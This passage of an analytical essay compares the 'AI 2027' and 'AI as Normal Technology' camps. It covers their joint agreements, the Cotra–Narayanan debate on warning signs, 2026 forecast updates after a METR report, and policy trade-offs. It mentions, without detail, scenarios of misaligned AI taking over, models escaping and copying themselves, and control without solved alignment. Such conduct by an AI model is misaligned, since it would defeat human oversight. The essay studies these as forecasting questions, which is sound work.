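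| **Essay:** intelligence alone gives little power | Most of the case that control is easy | Slow adoption by hospitals, courts and most firms |
| **Essay:** institutions can control AI without solving alignment | The low priority of catastrophic misalignment | The economic forecast |
| **Scenario:** AI soon automates AI research | The dates and the sudden acceleration | The worry about misaligned goals, on a longer timescale |
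| **Scenario:** rapid technical gains overcome outside obstacles | The transformation of the world within a few years | Very capable AI inside a few companies |
| **Scenario:** training produces misaligned goals | The takeover | The rapid gains |

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. They also write that their economic and safety arguments have little in common beyond a few basic premises, so a reader can accept one set without the other. These statements are hard to reconcile unless both sets of arguments depend heavily on the shared premises. The main shared premise is that superintelligence is either impossible or an incoherent idea, depending on the definition. If a system could be far more capable than people equipped with AI, the safety arguments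 would lose their main support, but the economic arguments could still hold because hospitals, for example, might still take decades to adopt the system.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, including slow diffusion, "speed limits" on progress and control without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that the cruxes he identified were quite different from theirs. Alexander was surprised that they had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. They had left it out because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better design wouldn't remove them. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. Self-improvement is therefore a crux for Alexander but only a consideration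 for Narayanan and Kapoor, an asymmetry of the kind Lewis noticed in his bet with Shulman.

### Eleven agreements

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop trying to find near-term questions on which the two groups strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the groups agreed on, and Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

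| Both groups agree that | Narayanan and Kapoor add | The "AI 2027" authors add |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Nothing further | It may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Humans will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research |
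| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Fixing these failures will take much longer than ten years | Developers will probably fix them within ten years |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Slow adoption will limit its effects, and people will have plenty left to do | Something more important than any earlier technology will soon follow |
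| Nobody has solved alignment | Other ways of controlling AI will help | Those will fail as AI becomes superhuman |
| AI must not control critical systems now | Nothing further | It might later, after rigorous proof that it is safe |
| Developers should accept audits and disclose their safety measures | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Governments need more expertise in AI | Nothing further | Nothing further |
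| Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| A secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous | Outside limits would probably slow it | It could bring very rapid gains |

Some of these agreements are weak. Both groups believe it is "possible" that AI will soon beat experts on the benchmarks, but someone who thinks this is 20% likely could agree with that as easily as someone who thinks it is 90% likely. Neither group would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029, which also commits them to little. The authors had also already shown they were willing to work together, so the two wider camps probably have less in common than these authors do.

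The agreement about strong AGI within a decade is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys it by then, their view has failed or is no longer useful. If nobody does, "AI 2027" will have been wrong about an outcome it treated as more likely than not. This comes close to the shared if-then statements that Sabien wanted from a double crux. But whether strong AGI will arrive soon is nearly the whole dispute, much as control was for LeCun and Yampolskiy, and it could take ten years to find out.

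The groups also mean different things by "strong AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they think no laboratory can produce it alone. They have argued that people might not know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the test had taken place.

The joint statement ends with a plan to develop measurements that would show early on which future the world is heading for, but it doesn't name any. In the comments, a reader asked what specific evidence in the next two or three years would most change each group's mind. Narayanan had already partly answered this in another conversation.

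### Whether warning signs would come in time

Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, shares much of the concern in *AI 2027* about a rapid transition. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), she asked Narayanan why he thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He answered that systems have to learn from real tasks in real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences. Cotra suggested that companies could get around this by training AI mostly on games, code and simulations, if the skills carried over to everything else. Narayanan agreed that if this worked well, it would be strong evidence against his view.

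They then turned to safety. Narayanan thinks people should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself. He would rather society met the problem first with weak models, so that its defences could grow like an immune system. Cotra pointed out that this assumes both that defenders will stay ahead and that, if they don't, there will be a clear warning before it is too late. Narayanan accepted that he was assuming both. He said that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things.

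Cotra tried to test this by supposing that a trial in 2025 had found that AI could already talk random high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and he preferred to restrict the necessary materials. Cotra asked him to assume that this was the first test. He then allowed that "some version of a pause" might be justified if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability away from attackers. A pause wouldn't do that if freely available models were already as good.

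Cotra thought she and Narayanan differed most on how quickly the risks might emerge and with how little warning. When she asked why he expected plenty of warning, he said that progress is continuous by default and that well-designed research can help keep it that way. He added that without continuity, the case for costly precautions would have the same structure as a case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. The comparison explains why policies would be hard to justify without warning signs, but it doesn't make warning signs more likely, so Cotra could accept it and still expect none.

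They made more progress when they discussed particular observations. Cotra imagined seeing inside AI companies and finding that AIs were leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views. He said the same of a general assistant, released in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. The assistant is an imperfect test because only Narayanan can say whether one is good enough, and his standard could change as assistants improve.

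The slow spread of AI mattered less to Narayanan and Cotra's disagreement than one might expect. Narayanan was thinking about when AI will have spread through the whole economy, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. Cotra was thinking about where the first explosive harm might occur, perhaps inside an AI company or among criminals who ignore regulations. Such harm could occur even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, so agreeing about the speed of adoption wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is.

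By the end of their discussion, Cotra and Narayanan had found a likely crux, named observations that bear on it, and agreed that AI companies should disclose more about how they use AI internally. Because Cotra asked most of the questions, we know several things that would alarm Narayanan but very little about what would reassure Cotra.

### The same news in November 2026

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts often. By November 2025 their median forecasts for strong AGI had moved later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI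 ones moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change followed a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after studying Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of test scores, and since October 2025 they had been gaining about 29, or 1.9 times as many. Other assumptions about how hard the questions were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Together, the two central figures imply that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before:

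1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also estimate a speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by this date was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

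One of the eleven agreements was that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 group agreed "only barely" at the time, a year before its new forecasts. Given those forecasts, most or all of its members probably no longer agree.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, the same day as the new forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

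METR's index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, so its finding is consistent with the papers being rejected. Each result fits one side of a disagreement the two groups recorded in 2025, about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. METR's investigation also came close to giving the view inside a company that Cotra had wanted. But its main estimate concerns test scores, whereas Narayanan had said that seeing companies give AI broad authority would sway him. Lifland and colleagues have some evidence closer to this, a graph published by Anthropic of how far AI has automated its research tasks, which they extrapolate to full automation in late 2027.

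The news therefore changed the AI 2027 team's views a lot but gave Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to change theirs. In their guide, written more than a year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, which is about what happens after capabilities improve. The warning keeps them from overreacting to each new release, but it also means that nearly all the evidence the AI 2027 team finds most persuasive has little bearing on the main claim of "AI as Normal Technology."

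Narayanan and Kapoor have changed what they study, though. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to building self-improving AI, and they hardly discussed it. Measuring progress towards it is now first on STABL's research agenda, partly to give them early warning if they are wrong.

The two groups come closer to drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence when they discuss how fast people are adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that each side was becoming more certain as more figures came out. People who think adoption is very fast often cite ChatGPT's 100 million users within about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, presented to a meeting of historians in November 2026, argued that people were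 taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

Jern and colleagues' networks show how people with different background beliefs can reasonably read the same evidence in opposite ways. But much of this disagreement is about whether to measure AI adoption by how many people have access to it or by how many hours they use it and what they do with it. Better statistics could settle that part, even if the forecasts stayed far apart.

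### Agreement on policy without agreement on the forecast

People can support the same policy for different reasons if it helps whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list many such policies, including whistleblower protection, early-warning systems, research on risks and more technical expertise in government. The AI 2027 team supports several of them in the joint statement.

Other policies help in one future and do harm in the other. If superintelligence is coming, it may be necessary to limit powerful AI to a few developers whom governments can watch. If AI is a normal technology, these limits concentrate power in those developers and leave everyone dependent on the same systems. Releasing models openly spreads power and reduces that dependence, but it makes powerful AI harder for governments to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can remove this conflict.

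A small calculation with made-up numbers shows where the forecast starts to matter. Let p be the chance that uncontrollable superintelligence is near. Suppose that requiring companies to report on their AI is worth 3 points if it is near and 1 point if it isn't. The rule is then a good idea for any value of p. Suppose that a ban on open release is worth 10 points if superintelligence is near, and costs 2 points if it isn't. The ban does more good than harm if

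10p − 2(1 − p) > 0, so p > 1/6, or about 17%.

Agreement on a policy is poor evidence of agreement on the risk. People who put the risk at 20% and 60% will both support the ban, while someone at 10% will oppose it, despite being much closer to the person at 20% than the person at 60% is.

Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't accept the calculation, because they don't trust anyone's value of p. They also think that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they don't know how to quantify the harm of breaking that principle. An estimate just above 17% therefore wouldn't persuade them. The disagreement over open models is partly moral, and more accurate forecasts of AI wouldn't resolve that part.

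This leaves the two groups far apart on slowing AI, as their November 2026 publications show. Lifland and colleagues call for AI companies to pause or at least substantially slow frontier development, ideally followed by an international agreement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticise people who treat slowing AI's improvement as the main way to keep society safe. They think these critics of the industry share its mistaken belief that AI's abilities alone will determine what happens to society.

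"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" both favor having outsiders examine AI companies, as METR has done. They disagree on what to do if an examination finds that AI is speeding up its own development. "AI 2027" treats that finding as a reason to stop, while "AI as Normal Technology" responds to the same finding by continuing to focus on making society more resilient.

An agreement about monitoring would be more useful if it specified in advance which results should lead to which actions. Narayanan has come closest to this so far in his answer about smallpox, where he named two conditions for a pause. He and Cotra could agree on those conditions without agreeing on how likely they are to be met, but they would still need to decide what counts as compelling evidence.
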